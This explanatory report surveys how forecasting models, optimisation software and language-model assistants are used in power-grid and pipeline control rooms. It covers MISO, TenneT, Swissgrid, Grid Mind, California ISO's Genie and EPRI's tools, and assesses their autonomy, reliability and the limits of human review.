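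MISO acknowledged that the model needed improvement and has since changed how it rates a day. The earlier method used only the hour of peak demand. On 16 March 2026 that hour was medium-risk, but nine earlier hours were high-risk, so the new method rated the whole day high-risk. Campbell also reports that the model performed well in a January 2025 storm. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from MISO itself, and a few storms are too few to establish how often the model will miss one.

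Most of the six system operators at a 2024 meeting summarised in AEMO's *AI in Power Systems* were also exploring machine learning for forecasting and setting reserves. MISO plans to extend its approach to regulation, the fastest of the three reserves. In *Regulation Reserve Forecasting at MISO*, Ross describes a first version based on operating procedures and a later one that would use a learned model. That model would only set how much regulation to buy, and conventional feedback would still control the reserve second by second.

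### When forecasts fail together

Buying forecasts from two suppliers protects an operator only if the suppliers make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that MISO's two suppliers made much the same ones. At the hour of peak demand in March 2025, the first supplier's forecasts were off by 1,799 megawatts on average, counting errors in either direction. Even with overestimates offsetting underestimates, they were 1,700 megawatts too low on average, so the overestimates must have been few or small. For the second supplier, the figures were 1,802 and 1,787.

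A weighted average could not have solved this, because it always lies between the suppliers' forecasts. If one supplier forecasts 69.0 gigawatts, the other forecasts 69.2 and the true figure is 71, any average is too low. In the model that Jiang and colleagues tested, only the separate correction can move the forecast outside that range. It reduced the average underestimate at the peak to 38 megawatts. But a correction learned from past errors helps only while the errors stay in the same direction, and during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 they changed direction. According to Modo Energy, an energy-market analyst, MISO's demand was 3,100 megawatts above forecast on 23 January and 3,600 below on 26 January.

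Demand forecasts probably share errors partly because they use the same weather forecast. On the hottest days, one degree Fahrenheit changes PJM's demand by about 2,600 megawatts, so even excellent demand models running on different software will all have large errors if they use the same wrong temperature.

The problem grows if neighbouring operators make the same error. If three operators each have 70 gigawatts of demand and a typical error of 1.4 gigawatts, and their errors are independent, some cancel and the typical combined error is 1.4 × √3, or about 2.4 gigawatts. If all three rely on a supplier whose forecasts are 2% too low everywhere, the combined shortfall is 4.2 gigawatts, and none of them has spare power to sell to the others. Whether this could happen in the US depends partly on which operators share a supplier, which is often hard to find out. Jiang and colleagues, for example,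 identify MISO's suppliers only as V1 and V2.

During Winter Storm Fern, two neighbouring grid operators erred in opposite directions. MISO had too little power in its northern and central regions on 24 January. It called on about two gigawatts of emergency resources, mostly customers who had agreed to cut their use, and bought emergency power. PJM had forecast demand above its winter record of 147 gigawatts, but actual demand stayed below 140, according to *Winter Storm Fern Analysis* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. PJM suggested that demand was lower because the weather was much warmer than forecast and buildings had closed. It was able to send MISO emergency power, perhaps partly because its overestimate had left more power stations ready to run. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) describes a cold spell the month before, when the weather was colder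 than forecast.

Forecasts were only one cause of MISO's emergency. MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) also cites power-station failures and low wind as causes. Some of the reserves were in the south and could not reach the regions that needed them, but the program that commits stations at short notice could not account for this. A larger reserve requirement from a better risk model would not have helped if the program had bought the extra reserve in the south too. A separate software fault left MISO without final prices for about 11 hours. RTO Insider's *MISO Details Pricing Issues, Slow Market Solves During Winter Max Gen Emergency* (2026) reported that the complexity of the problem also slowed the optimisation that selects plants in the day-ahead market. Conventional software contributed to these problems at least as clearly as learned models did.

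### Automated bids from batteries

Owners of large batteries also rely on forecasts. They make money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, so they have to predict prices every day. Software can do the forecasting and bidding without human supervision, and only the price forecast needs a learned model. An optimisation program uses the forecast to decide when to charge and discharge, then submits the bids. The grid operator's dispatch program accepts or rejects them, and the battery's controller follows the resulting instructions.

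For example, an owner has a battery that can deliver 100 megawatts for two hours, and the model forecasts a price of $20 per megawatt-hour at midday and $90 from 19:00 to 21:00. With losses of 15%, the owner must buy about 235 megawatt-hours for $4,700 to sell 200 for $18,000, a gain of $13,300 before other costs. If the model wrongly forecasts the peak at 17:00, the software may sell all the power then at $40 per megawatt-hour, and the owner receives $8,000 instead of $18,000. The battery is also then empty when its power would be most valuable to the grid.

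For the owner, this is a bounded closed loop. The software moves money and electricity without approval, but the battery's controller prevents overcharging, and the dispatch program keeps flows within the grid's limits. As with demand forecasts, neither safeguard catches a believable mistake. For the grid operator, a bid from software is the same kind of input as one from a human trader.

Virtual power plants work similarly. They are groups of small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, that software operates like a single power station. A model may also need to predict how many devices will respond. If 20,000 home batteries can deliver five kilowatts each, their combined maximum is 100 megawatts. An operator that expects 80% to respond might offer 80 megawatts. If only 65% do, the grid is 15 megawatts short, which ordinary reserves can easily cover.

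The amount of battery capacity that runs this way has not been established. Total battery capacity gives only an upper limit, since some batteries have human traders or follow fixed schedules, and a bid looks the same whether a person or software wrote it. ERCOT's review lists predicting when batteries will charge and discharge as a potential use of machine learning, and battery control and bidding strategy as possible uses of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It does not include a count of the batteries in Texas that already work this way.

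The risk to the grid depends on how many batteries share a price model. If 30 batteries like the one above used the same mistaken forecast, three gigawatts could be missing at 19:00, more than twice the demand error in the earlier example. Such mistakes are most likely in unusual weather, for which a model has few past examples. Modo Energy reports that during Fern, day-ahead prices were as much as $894 per megawatt-hour below the real-time price in Minnesota and up to $712 above it in Louisiana. A battery owner who relied on the day-ahead price in Minnesota could have sold the stored energy hours too early.

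## Recommended and automatic switching on transmission grids

A dispatch program sets how much each power station produces, but it cannot send the power down a chosen line. Electricity spreads over every available path and flows most heavily where it meets the least opposition, so one line can overload while a neighbouring line has spare capacity. Operators usually relieve this congestion by redispatch, paying a power station on one side of the congested line to produce less and another on the far side to produce more. They can also change the paths themselves by opening and closing switches, which is much cheaper. Software already recommends such switching to operators in the Netherlands. It is harder to establish whether a learned model controls a transmission grid anywhere without an operator's approval.

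### How a switch moves power

Suppose two wind farms feed 160 and 140 megawatts into the same substation, and two lines carry the power to a city. Each line can take 180 megawatts. Line 1 has half the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of line 2, so it carries two thirds of the total, or 200 megawatts, which is 11% over its limit.

Inside the substation, the lines and wind farms connect to two metal conductors called busbars. A switch called a coupler joins the busbars, and while it is closed they act as one. The operator can put line 1 and the larger wind farm on one busbar, put line 2 and the smaller wind farm on the other, and open the coupler. Power from each wind farm can then leave the substation only through the line on the same busbar.

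| Action | Line 1 (MW) | Line 2 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| None, coupler closed | 200 | 100 |
| Redispatch: cut wind output by 30 MW | 180 | 90 |
| Switching: open the coupler | 160 | 140 |

Switching saves the cost of replacing 30 megawatts of wind power, but it makes the larger wind farm depend on a single line. Operators plan by the N-1 rule, under which the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any one component. This small grid breaks the rule whether the coupler is open or closed. With the coupler closed, losing line 1 would push all 300 megawatts onto line 2, and with it open, the same loss would cut off a wind farm. Real substations have more lines, and some arrangements satisfy the rule, but they are hard to find because the number of combinations multiplies with each substation. In their survey *Power Grid Topology Control*, Han, Xu and Hill (2026) describe this flexibility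 as "significantly underutilized", although the breakers it needs are already in place.

### How GridOptions searches

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, built a tool called GridOptions to find these arrangements. Its first version covered nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks had changed the usual flows. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a search that begins in the evening with forecasts of the next day's generation and demand.

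The program first calculates the flow on every line for every permitted arrangement and every hour, both in normal operation and after each possible single failure. For speed, it uses the DC approximation, a simplified calculation that ignores voltage differences and losses. The program excludes arrangements with more than three open couplers, those with fewer than two branches on a busbar, and those in which one failure would cut off part of the grid. The wind-farm example would be excluded for the last two reasons.

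Next, the program keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for many hours in a row. It treats the day as a route through a network, in which each stop is an arrangement at a particular hour and each step carries penalties for switching and for heavily loaded lines. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total penalty. The program repeats this with many random weightings of the penalties, since one operator may care most about spare capacity and another about switching as little as possible. It then picks 20 to 30 varied plans from the results and checks them with a full calculation in TenneT's regular power-system software.

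Nothing in this procedure is fitted to data. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as one possible way to speed it up later. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) lists "machine learning-led topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion, but does not explain the phrase. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, June 2026), which has two co-authors at TenneT, still describes GridOptions as dynamic programming combined with hand-made screening rules. Unless TenneT has added a component it has not described, GridOptions, the best-known "AI" tool for switching on a transmission grid, is mathematical optimisation. A learned model could still influence GridOptions through the forecasts it receives.

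Operators see the plans in a table that lists, for each hour, the heaviest line loading, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. The developers, Viebahn and colleagues, report that fairly simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. They left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article.

The first version to go into use only tested a fixed shortlist of plans, which TenneT gave to operators, against each day's new forecast. Running the full search for new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans every evening before they could trust them. TenneT expected to revise the shortlist about once a month, after discussing new plans with the operators.

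### Who decides and who switches

In April 2025, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues wrote in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that deploying AI-based decision support in transmission control rooms was "still in its infancy". Their paper came from AI4REALNET, a research project with European and Swiss public funding that studies AI for operating power grids, railways and air traffic. Their judgement carries some weight because one of them, Jan Viebahn, is the lead developer of GridOptions and had little reason to understate the field's progress.

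Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three ways for people and AI to work together. In AI-assisted full human control, the software gathers information and may propose options, but a person carries out every action. In joint decision-making, both can decide and act, and each has to keep track of what the other is doing. In full AI-based control, the software performs whole tasks alone, while a person coordinates them and can take over after a fault. GridOptions offers only the first. The researchers want evidence that it is reliable before anyone tries the other two, and note that it does not yet quantify how uncertain its results are.

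*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis from October 2025, reports on a visit to one of TenneT's control rooms. Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its plans with their own judgement, and Koster describes the program as "in an early stage of development". The operators start every switching action themselves. Even a routine one requires them to coordinate with staff on site, who could be working beside the equipment.

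An incident during the visit shows the limits of planning a day ahead. The load on a line rose to 110% of its limit and then to 120%, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The senior operator tested two switching options in the control system's simulation, but neither was enough. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which relieved the line but temporarily gave up N-1 security, and arranged redispatch with two producers. The overload occurred because a plant that had declared an output of zero was producing 70 megawatts. Koster does not report that GridOptions was used during the incident, and a plan based on the same forecast would have contained the same error.

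The operators Koster watched routinely checked one system against another before acting, because they were responsible for the result. This is some evidence that approval does not become a formality, though two half-shifts are a small sample. Koster does not report how many GridOptions plans operators accepted, changed or refused.

### Faster searches since 2025

TenneT has since removed part of the computing bottleneck. In April 2026, IT Brief UK reported that ReFlow, a new platform that uses conventional simulation software, ran the operator's standard security calculations at least ten times faster.

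Methods of searching for switching plans have also improved. Groeneveld and colleagues tested an exact method on one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With all couplers closed, the worst N-1 loading that day reached 144%. Between about 20,000 and 39,000 arrangements were available each hour, so there were more than 10^100 possible plans for the day. By grouping consecutive hours with the same arrangement, the method found every best trade-off, within set limits on switching, in under three minutes, excluding the lengthy flow calculations beforehand. One plan brought the loading below 100% with a single change of arrangement during the day, and another brought it to about 80% with five. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate plans by mixing and altering them, found no plan below 100% in half an hour.

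A learned method may produce plausible plans but miss much better ones, and nobody will know without an exact answer to compare them with. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest, as future work, training an agent to imitate their method. They also caution that a loading below 100% in the simplified calculation does not guarantee safe voltages, stability or correct operation of the protective relays.

Similar work is under way elsewhere in Europe. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) applies an evolutionary search, designed to finish within 15 minutes, to planning data from two European operators. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a research project on neural networks whose structure follows the grid's connections.

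How much operators could gain depends on what they already do by hand. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* found that switching could in theory improve the study's overall measure of congestion costs by up to 50.7%, but the measures German operators had already planned for the following day achieved about 70% of that improvement.

Operators also reject some plans that an algorithm recommends. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut (2026)* tested an algorithm on past situations in the German grid, and operators replied that some of its actions might not be worth the effort of, for example, coordinating with power-plant staff. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed arrangements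 of the grid to operators, asked "would you switch this topology, and if not why?", and added their objections as constraints on the search for new arrangements.

### Agents trained on simulated grids

Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French transmission operator RTE, did much to develop the idea that a learned model might do the switching. Most of the prominent entries use reinforcement learning. A neural network, called the agent, chooses actions on a simulated grid and receives a reward or penalty for the result. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward.

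The simulated grids grew from 14 substations in 2019 to 118 in later editions. The simulation advances in five-minute steps, and at each step the agent may rearrange a substation, reconnect a line, change the output of a power station, or do nothing. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. If the grid can no longer supply its customers, the run ends in a blackout. The score depends on how long the agent keeps the grid running and on the cost of losses and redispatch. In the 2020 editions, an agent that never acted scored zero, and a score of 100 required keeping the grid running through every scenario at low cost.

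A rule-based agent that waits until a line is nearly full, tries each action from a shortlist in the simulator, and takes the best is a stronger baseline than doing nothing. On the competition's test scenarios, a well-designed agent of this kind has performed about as well as a learned one, whose main advantage was speed. Many successful entries combine the two, using fixed rules to decide when to act and a neural network to narrow down the choice of action. *Power Grid Congestion Management* (2022) proposes a related combination based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, in which a neural network guides a search through possible switching sequences. Groeneveld and colleagues note that an AlphaZero approach reduced redispatch but needed a great deal of training and computation.

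A high score in simulation falls far short of justifying letting an agent switch a live grid. An agent that survived 99 of 100 simulated weeks would do very well in a competition, but a real grid with that record would black out about once every two years. The simulator also leaves out conditions that operators face. It has no maintenance crews working beside breakers, and it includes a plant that declares zero output but produces 70 megawatts only if its designers thought of that case. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project on four methods of optimising switching, concluded that operators would still have to check extensively for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and unwanted flows into lower-voltage grids. TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023) session presented that year's winners and included talks by the grid operators Elia and TenneT on the obstacles to using such agents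 on real grids.

### Grid Mind and the Chinese control centres

The strongest reported candidate for learned control of a transmission grid is Grid Mind, from the Californian research institute of State Grid, China's largest grid company. In their June 2019 slides, *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) present it as "autonomous grid dispatch and control". It adjusts voltage and does not switch lines. Voltage must stay close to its intended value everywhere on the grid, and operators influence it mainly through generators' voltage setpoints.

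*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), by a different team, describes an early Grid Mind experiment in simulation. The standard test grid had 14 nodes and five generators, which made it far smaller than the grid of a Chinese province. The agent received the voltage at each node and chose a setpoint for every generator. The researchers varied each load at random between 80% and 120% of normal, and the agent's choice counted as a success if all voltages were within 5% of their nominal value.

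Grid Mind's developers later reported a prototype in the control centre of State Grid's company in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. This shows that the prototype was connected to live data, but not whether it sent setpoints to generators or only displayed suggestions. The developers' wording allows both readings. In the abstract of *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*, they call the agent "closed-loop" but explain that its strategies are meant "to support grid operators" in taking timely action.

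The abbreviation AVC adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Chinese grid companies have for many years run automatic voltage control, in which a conventional optimisation program sends setpoints to power stations without approval. Grid Mind's developers use the same abbreviation for their method, autonomous voltage control. A report that AVC operates in closed loop across a province may therefore describe a system with no learned model.

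The Grid Mind installation in Jiangsu is a reported prototype, and the public record does not establish whether its commands ever reached generators automatically. If they did, it is also unclear for how long, over what area and within what limits. An operator's log that separated executed commands from suggestions would settle most of these questions.

The evidence for learned dispatch in China is weaker still. In *GRIDDPG*, Yang, Dong and colleagues trained an agent to adjust generation during the day and tested it on a simulator called SG-126. Simulator results cannot show what any Chinese control centre runs.

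### Automatic activation in Switzerland

A better-documented case is at Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, though it involves balancing supply and demand rather than switching. Swissgrid corrects imbalances by activating reserves, which it calls control energy. It prefers a reserve that operators traditionally activate by hand and saves the automatic reserve for critical situations. Its Optimizer Autopilot now activates control energy without waiting for an operator.

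The software began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, partly because it took too much of their time. Swissgrid (2026) says in a blog post that it brought interns into the control centre to help raise usage. It then connected the recommendations directly to the operating process and put the automatic version into service between January and May 2025. Operators still review the results regularly. Usage figures for an advisory tool may therefore partly reflect how hard management pushed its use.

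In its report on the 2025 financial year, Swissgrid (2026) adds that activation is automatic only "up to a certain threshold", which it does not specify. It credits the software with saving about €20 million that year. Swissgrid spent 177 million francs on control energy in 2025, so the saving would be roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have paid. Swissgrid gives no baseline for the claimed saving, and no outside body appears to have checked it.

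The software's place on the five-level scale depends on which part of it is learned. Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, attributes the monitoring, evaluation and activation as a whole to AI. The learned part is probably the forecast of the coming imbalance, since choosing the cheapest offer requires only a comparison of prices. The system is automatic input if a conventional program turns the forecast into an order, and a bounded closed loop if the learned model determines the order itself. In both cases the threshold limits how much a bad forecast can activate, but nobody approves individual activations, which puts Swissgrid further along than anything TenneT has described.

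## Language-model assistants and agents in control rooms

Swissgrid's software activates reserves without waiting for an operator. Genie, the language-model system that the California ISO announced in 2025, has much less authority. It checks requests to take power lines and generators out of service, mostly for maintenance. GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California's Electric Grid* explains that Genie does not deal with customers losing power, though Slashdot's *California Set To Become First US State To Manage Power Outages* might give that impression.

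The California ISO runs the grid for about 80% of the state, and its RC West unit oversees grid reliability in much of the western US. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that RC West receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which supplies Genie.

A company might ask to take a line out of service from 08:00 to 15:00 and add in a typed note that a nearby breaker will stay open until 18:00. If nobody reads the note, studies of the next day will treat the breaker as closed from 15:00, and operators may rely on a path that is unavailable. Before the pilot, GovTech reports, staff looked for such problems by hand at about 18:00 each day. They read through the next day's planned outages, searched for keywords and calculated the effect on the power supply.

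### What Genie's agents do

An agent in this sense is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool such as a database search, the program runs it, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Khuhro describes several kinds of agent, which share information through a program called an orchestrator.

| Agent | What it reads | What it produces | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
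| Workflow | Next-day outage requests, past outages | A report that flags anomalies | Every night |
| Advisor | Operating procedures, historical data | Answers with citations | When someone asks |
| Recon | Critical outages and changing conditions | Alerts to staff | Continuously |
| "Autonomous" | Inputs of the other agents | A mix of analysis, alerts and advice | When an event or the orchestrator triggers it |

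Staff see the results in a chat window, in the nightly reports and on a map that also shows each area's spare capacity. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes some of the steps behind the reports. One agent scans the requests and their free-form notes for terms in the ISO's dictionary and flags possible discrepancies, such as the one involving the breaker in the example. Another looks for past outages that involved similar equipment, locations or procedures.

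The Workflow agent analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes. Khuhro estimates that manual review takes roughly 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages. The eight minutes are only computing time, and people still review the results, so the saving depends on how many hours reviewers spend now, which Khuhro does not report. In July 2025 the ISO was still working out how long the manual review took, to establish a baseline.

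According to Khuhro, reviewers keep final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation. Khuhro does not list the agents' permissions in detail, but none of the functions described involves approving an outage or sending a command to equipment.

### "Agentic" software and authority over the grid

The term "agentic" describes how a system's software chooses its next step, but not what the system can change. Automatic generation control contains no agent, yet it adjusts power stations directly. Genie's agents can plan a series of searches and write a report without help, but a person decides what happens to the outage request.

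What an agent can do depends on its tools. If the tools can only search records and write reports, the worst direct result of an error is a bad report. Adding a tool that sends setpoints to generators would let the same agent move equipment, with no other change to the software. A useful inventory would list every tool an agent can call and mark those that write to a control system. OATI expects eventually to have hundreds of agents on the platform, so someone would have to keep that list up to date.

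The label "autonomous" can mislead in the same way. Khuhro uses it for agents that an event can start without a request from staff, meaning that they are autonomous in when they run. Genie is advisory on the five-level scale, based on its supplier's description. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy's note on AI in grid operations, describes adoption in real-time autonomous control as limited.

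### Pilot or production

Khuhro writes that Genie is "live in a production environment". The California ISO's own published accounts are more cautious. In July 2025, Mainzer told the ISO's board in the *CEO report* (2025) that the pilot would provide "decision support" to control room operations, drawing on the outage management system, operating procedures and OASIS, the ISO's public database of market information. Mainzer noted that separate and sometimes partial automations had done this work before, and hoped to decide by the end of the year whether to use Genie further.

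At the end of 2025, both Mainzer's *ISO 2025 Year in Review* and Mainzer's *CEO report* (2025) for December still called Genie a pilot. The programme for a joint session of the ISO and OATI in February 2026, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), described the platform as "being developed". Neither Mainzer's *CEO report* (2026) for April nor the slides for CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2026) in August mention Genie. Both documents cover other business, so the omission is only weak evidence against the move to production, but neither document confirms it.

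The evidence for the pilot is grade 2 because the operator confirms it. The claims about production use and speed are closer to grade 1. Khuhro attributes them to a conference talk by Gopakumar Gopinathan, an adviser at the ISO, so they probably have the operator's support, but the published account is the supplier's and contains no error rates. OATI also overstated at least one claim when it told reporters that Genie was, to its knowledge, "the first instance of AI supporting real grid operations". Australia's market operator was using a neural network to forecast demand for dispatch years earlier.

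### eGridGPT and SEA-IT

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has designed an assistant to help operators make decisions faster. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work. An operator asks a question while live measurements arrive from the SCADA system. A language model suggests actions, and the software tests them in a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that uses current data. The software discards those that would cause serious trouble, and the operator chooses among the rest. eGridGPT cannot carry out a suggestion automatically.

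The laboratory's test was much narrower than this design. Grid companies often use different names for the same equipment in their real-time and planning models, and matching them can take staff several weeks. Choi and colleagues gave the task to Mistral 7B, a small language model with about seven billion weights, which finished within a minute. They then used the matches to build a planning model and simulate a past event. The simulated power flow on one major path and frequency at one point were close to those from the real-time model. This is good evidence that the most important matches were right, but a few wrong matches at minor substations might barely affect either measurement. The test also provides little evidence about the quality of advice in an emergency.

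*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design in which the language model writes short programs that call conventional analysis tools. If one study predicts cascading outages, the model writes another program to test a change in generation or switching. The laboratory has a simulator for such work, with years of historical data from the western grid. An AVEVA conference session also advertised a connection between eGridGPT and the company's PI System, which stores industrial measurements. Such a connection would supply data, but would not by itself show that any control room used the assistant.

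A control room may receive 1,000 alarms in an hour, according to Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. The laboratory's alarm tool, SEA-IT, groups and explains the alarms, looks up operating instructions and proposes next steps. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a dashboard that runs the model on local computers, but does not name any utility that uses it.

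Security rules are one reason for running the model locally. According to Kroposki's slides, the rules for critical North American grid systems do not currently allow cloud services. Researchers at Pacific Northwest, another US laboratory, think the rules leave more scope for cloud services and, according to Khuhro, pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant cloud applications for control rooms. OATI runs Genie in its own data centres. Running a model locally can make an assistant less capable, because a model that fits on a utility's own computers is usually smaller than the best ones available online.

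### EPRI's alarm and study assistants

EPRI, a research institute that works with power companies, has a tool similar to SEA-IT called aLLarMa. EPRI (2026) presents it as a way to query alarm records in plain English, such as finding voltage alarms at a substation or "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. The screen shows the question, a diagram of the equipment, a table of results and the model's explanation. Novices can ask for more context and experts for less. An earlier EPRI prototype for querying alarm text appears in the institute's report *Control Room of the Future*.

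The application can use real-time or stored data, and anyone can try a demonstration. In 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions. It describes the online version for a single substation as "early stage", and its presentation reports no use in a working control room.

EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, works on engineering studies. An engineer sets a goal and approves a scope of work, a group of agents runs simulations and writes a report, and the engineer reviews the results. On long tasks, an agent stops after processing a set amount of text and a new run continues from the latest files, because EPRI expects agents to perform worse when their working memory gets too full.

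One planned role is to check and update the settings of protective relays. An offline tool used this way could affect equipment after a long delay. Suppose Raphson proposes a setting that is too sensitive, an engineer approves it, and a technician installs it. Months later, the relay may disconnect a healthy line within a fraction of a second, although no language model is connected to the grid. The engineer's review is the main safeguard, and there is plenty of time for it. EPRI labels its trials with protection software as research experiments.

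| Tool | Live data? | Can it write to a control system? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Yes, according to Khuhro | No such function described | Supplier: production; operator in December 2025: pilot |
| eGridGPT | In the design; the test used simulations | No | Research |
| SEA-IT | Intended for live alarms | Unclear for some proposed steps | Research dashboard |
| aLLarMa | Can use it | No such function described | Public demonstration |
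| Raphson | Works on grid models | No such function described | Research |

### How an assistant can mislead an operator

The best-known risk of language models is that they make up information. According to Khuhro, the Pacific Northwest researchers found that models made up types of grid data and sometimes wrote database queries in the wrong language. Such mistakes are often easy to catch because the database rejects the query, but a valid query for the wrong information is harder to notice.

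EPRI claims that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations". EPRI's slides give no test results for the second claim, and it is too broad even if the separation works perfectly. For example, if an operator asks for all voltage alarms since 14:00 and the model writes a query that starts at 15:00, every alarm in the table will be real but the first hour will be missing. Showing the query's time range beside the table would help more than a general assurance that the data is genuine.

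Data can also be accurate but out of date. Choi and colleagues point out that a model trained on historical data lacks the grid's latest configuration, so the software has to supply it with current measurements. Control room data changes every four to ten seconds, so an explanation that takes 20 seconds to produce may describe a grid that has already changed. Procedures also change, though more slowly. The agenda for the RC West committee's August meeting included recently published procedures and upcoming revisions. If Genie's library still contains an old version, the Advisor agent may give a wrong answer with a genuine citation, so the reviewer would need to check the document's date as well as its text.

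Missed events are harder to detect because nothing appears on the screen to check. At the conference where Gopinathan spoke, an audience member asked how to test for them. The panel recommended comparing the AI's output with conventional methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people involved as a second check. But people can catch a missed problem only if they also examine what the software did not flag, and much of the time saved comes from skipping that work.

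Suppose 10 of a night's 500 outage requests contain a serious mistake, and the software flags nine of them along with 41 sound requests. Staff who read only the 50 flagged requests avoid 90% of the reading but miss one serious mistake every night. If they also check 45 of the other 450 at random, they have a one-in-ten chance of finding it, so over 100 nights they would expect to find about ten of the 100 missed mistakes. Random checks would therefore catch few of the missed mistakes, but they are a good way to estimate how often the software fails. OATI created artificial test cases during the pilot, and publishing the share that Genie missed would be more informative than publishing its speed.

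Over-trust makes each of these errors more dangerous. Kroposki's slides illustrate an emergency in which SEA-IT prompts the operator for a yes or no before each step: restarting a data link that has stopped sending measurements, rerunning a power-flow calculation, and redispatching generation. The prompts look alike, but the calculation changes nothing on the grid, restarting the link affects a working communications system, and redispatch would change the output of power stations. The slides do not make clear whether a "yes" to redispatch would start a simulation or send real instructions. After approving several harmless steps, an operator could approve the last one without properly considering it.

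The laboratory's next steps include fully automating the digital twin and eGridGPT together, and its vision of future control rooms includes automation "especially in emergency condition". Automation is appealing in emergencies because they leave the least time for human review, but Choi's 2026 presentation lists extreme cases the AI has never trained on among the obstacles to using it in grid operations.

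## Leak detection and pump control on pipelines

Most leak alarms in oil pipeline control rooms are false, and grid control rooms have the same problem with their alarms. Stopping a line for a false alarm is expensive, but dismissing a real one can let oil run into a river for hours. Researchers have tried to use machine learning to tell real leaks from false alarms, but they have published few field tests, and the results are mixed. The software that does the most to run pumps without approval may not use machine learning.

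### How a controller runs an oil pipeline

Pump stations raise the pressure in a pipeline, and friction lowers it before the next station. The pressure must stay below the pipe's limit but high enough everywhere to keep the liquid from partly turning to vapour. A person, known in this industry as the controller, watches flows and pressures on a SCADA screen, starts and stops pumps, opens valves and chooses pressure setpoints. Local control loops then hold the pressure at those setpoints.

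Vicki Knott trained as a control room operator for the Keystone pipeline and now runs CruxOCM, which sells pipeline automation. In SI Foundry's *CruxOCM Shaping the Next Era of Energy Automation*, Knott says controllers can spend more than an hour clicking in SCADA almost once a second. Knott also estimates that busy long-distance lines leave 5–10% of their capacity unused, because nobody can keep recalculating the highest safe pressure by hand.

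### The smallest leak a balance can find

The simplest leak check compares what enters the pipe with what leaves it. It also has to allow for line pack, the amount of liquid inside the pipe, which grows when the pressure rises:

suspected leak = volume in − volume out − increase in line pack

Suppose that in one hour a pipeline's inlet meter records 1,000 cubic metres, its outlet meter records 991, and the estimated line pack, the amount of fluid held in the pipe, grows by 3. That leaves 6 cubic metres unaccounted for, which may be measurement error rather than a leak. If the two meters and the line-pack estimate are each typically wrong by 2 cubic metres over the hour, the balance is typically wrong by √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.5 cubic metres.

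With the alarm set at three times the typical error, hourly checks would produce about one false alarm a month, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. At twice the typical error, they would produce about four a week. The missing six cubic metres would not trigger the alarm at either setting. A balance over a longer period can detect smaller leaks, because random meter errors partly cancel and only the line pack at the start and end of the period affects the result.

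| Length of balance | Typical error (m³) | Alarm threshold (m³) | Leak rate that reaches it (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 4 hours | 6.0 | 18.0 | 4.5 |
| 24 hours | 14.0 | 42.0 | 1.75 |

Averaging over a day delays detection, so a leak of 1.75 cubic metres an hour spills 42 cubic metres before the daily balance reaches its threshold. Averaging also does not remove a constant error. If the inlet meter always reads 0.2% too high, the line seems to leak 2 cubic metres an hour until someone corrects the meter. The US pipeline safety regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), warns that some small leaks are too small to detect because of the line's hydraulics, the accuracy of the detectors and the alarm settings.

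Thieves who tap pipelines often take less than this. *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) compiles operators' reports for 2024. None of the eight thefts with an estimated flow rate exceeded 5 cubic metres an hour, and half were below 1. Operators reported how they discovered eight taps; routine surveillance found four and an automatic detection system found one. These numbers are too small to establish a detection rate, but they are consistent with the arithmetic above.

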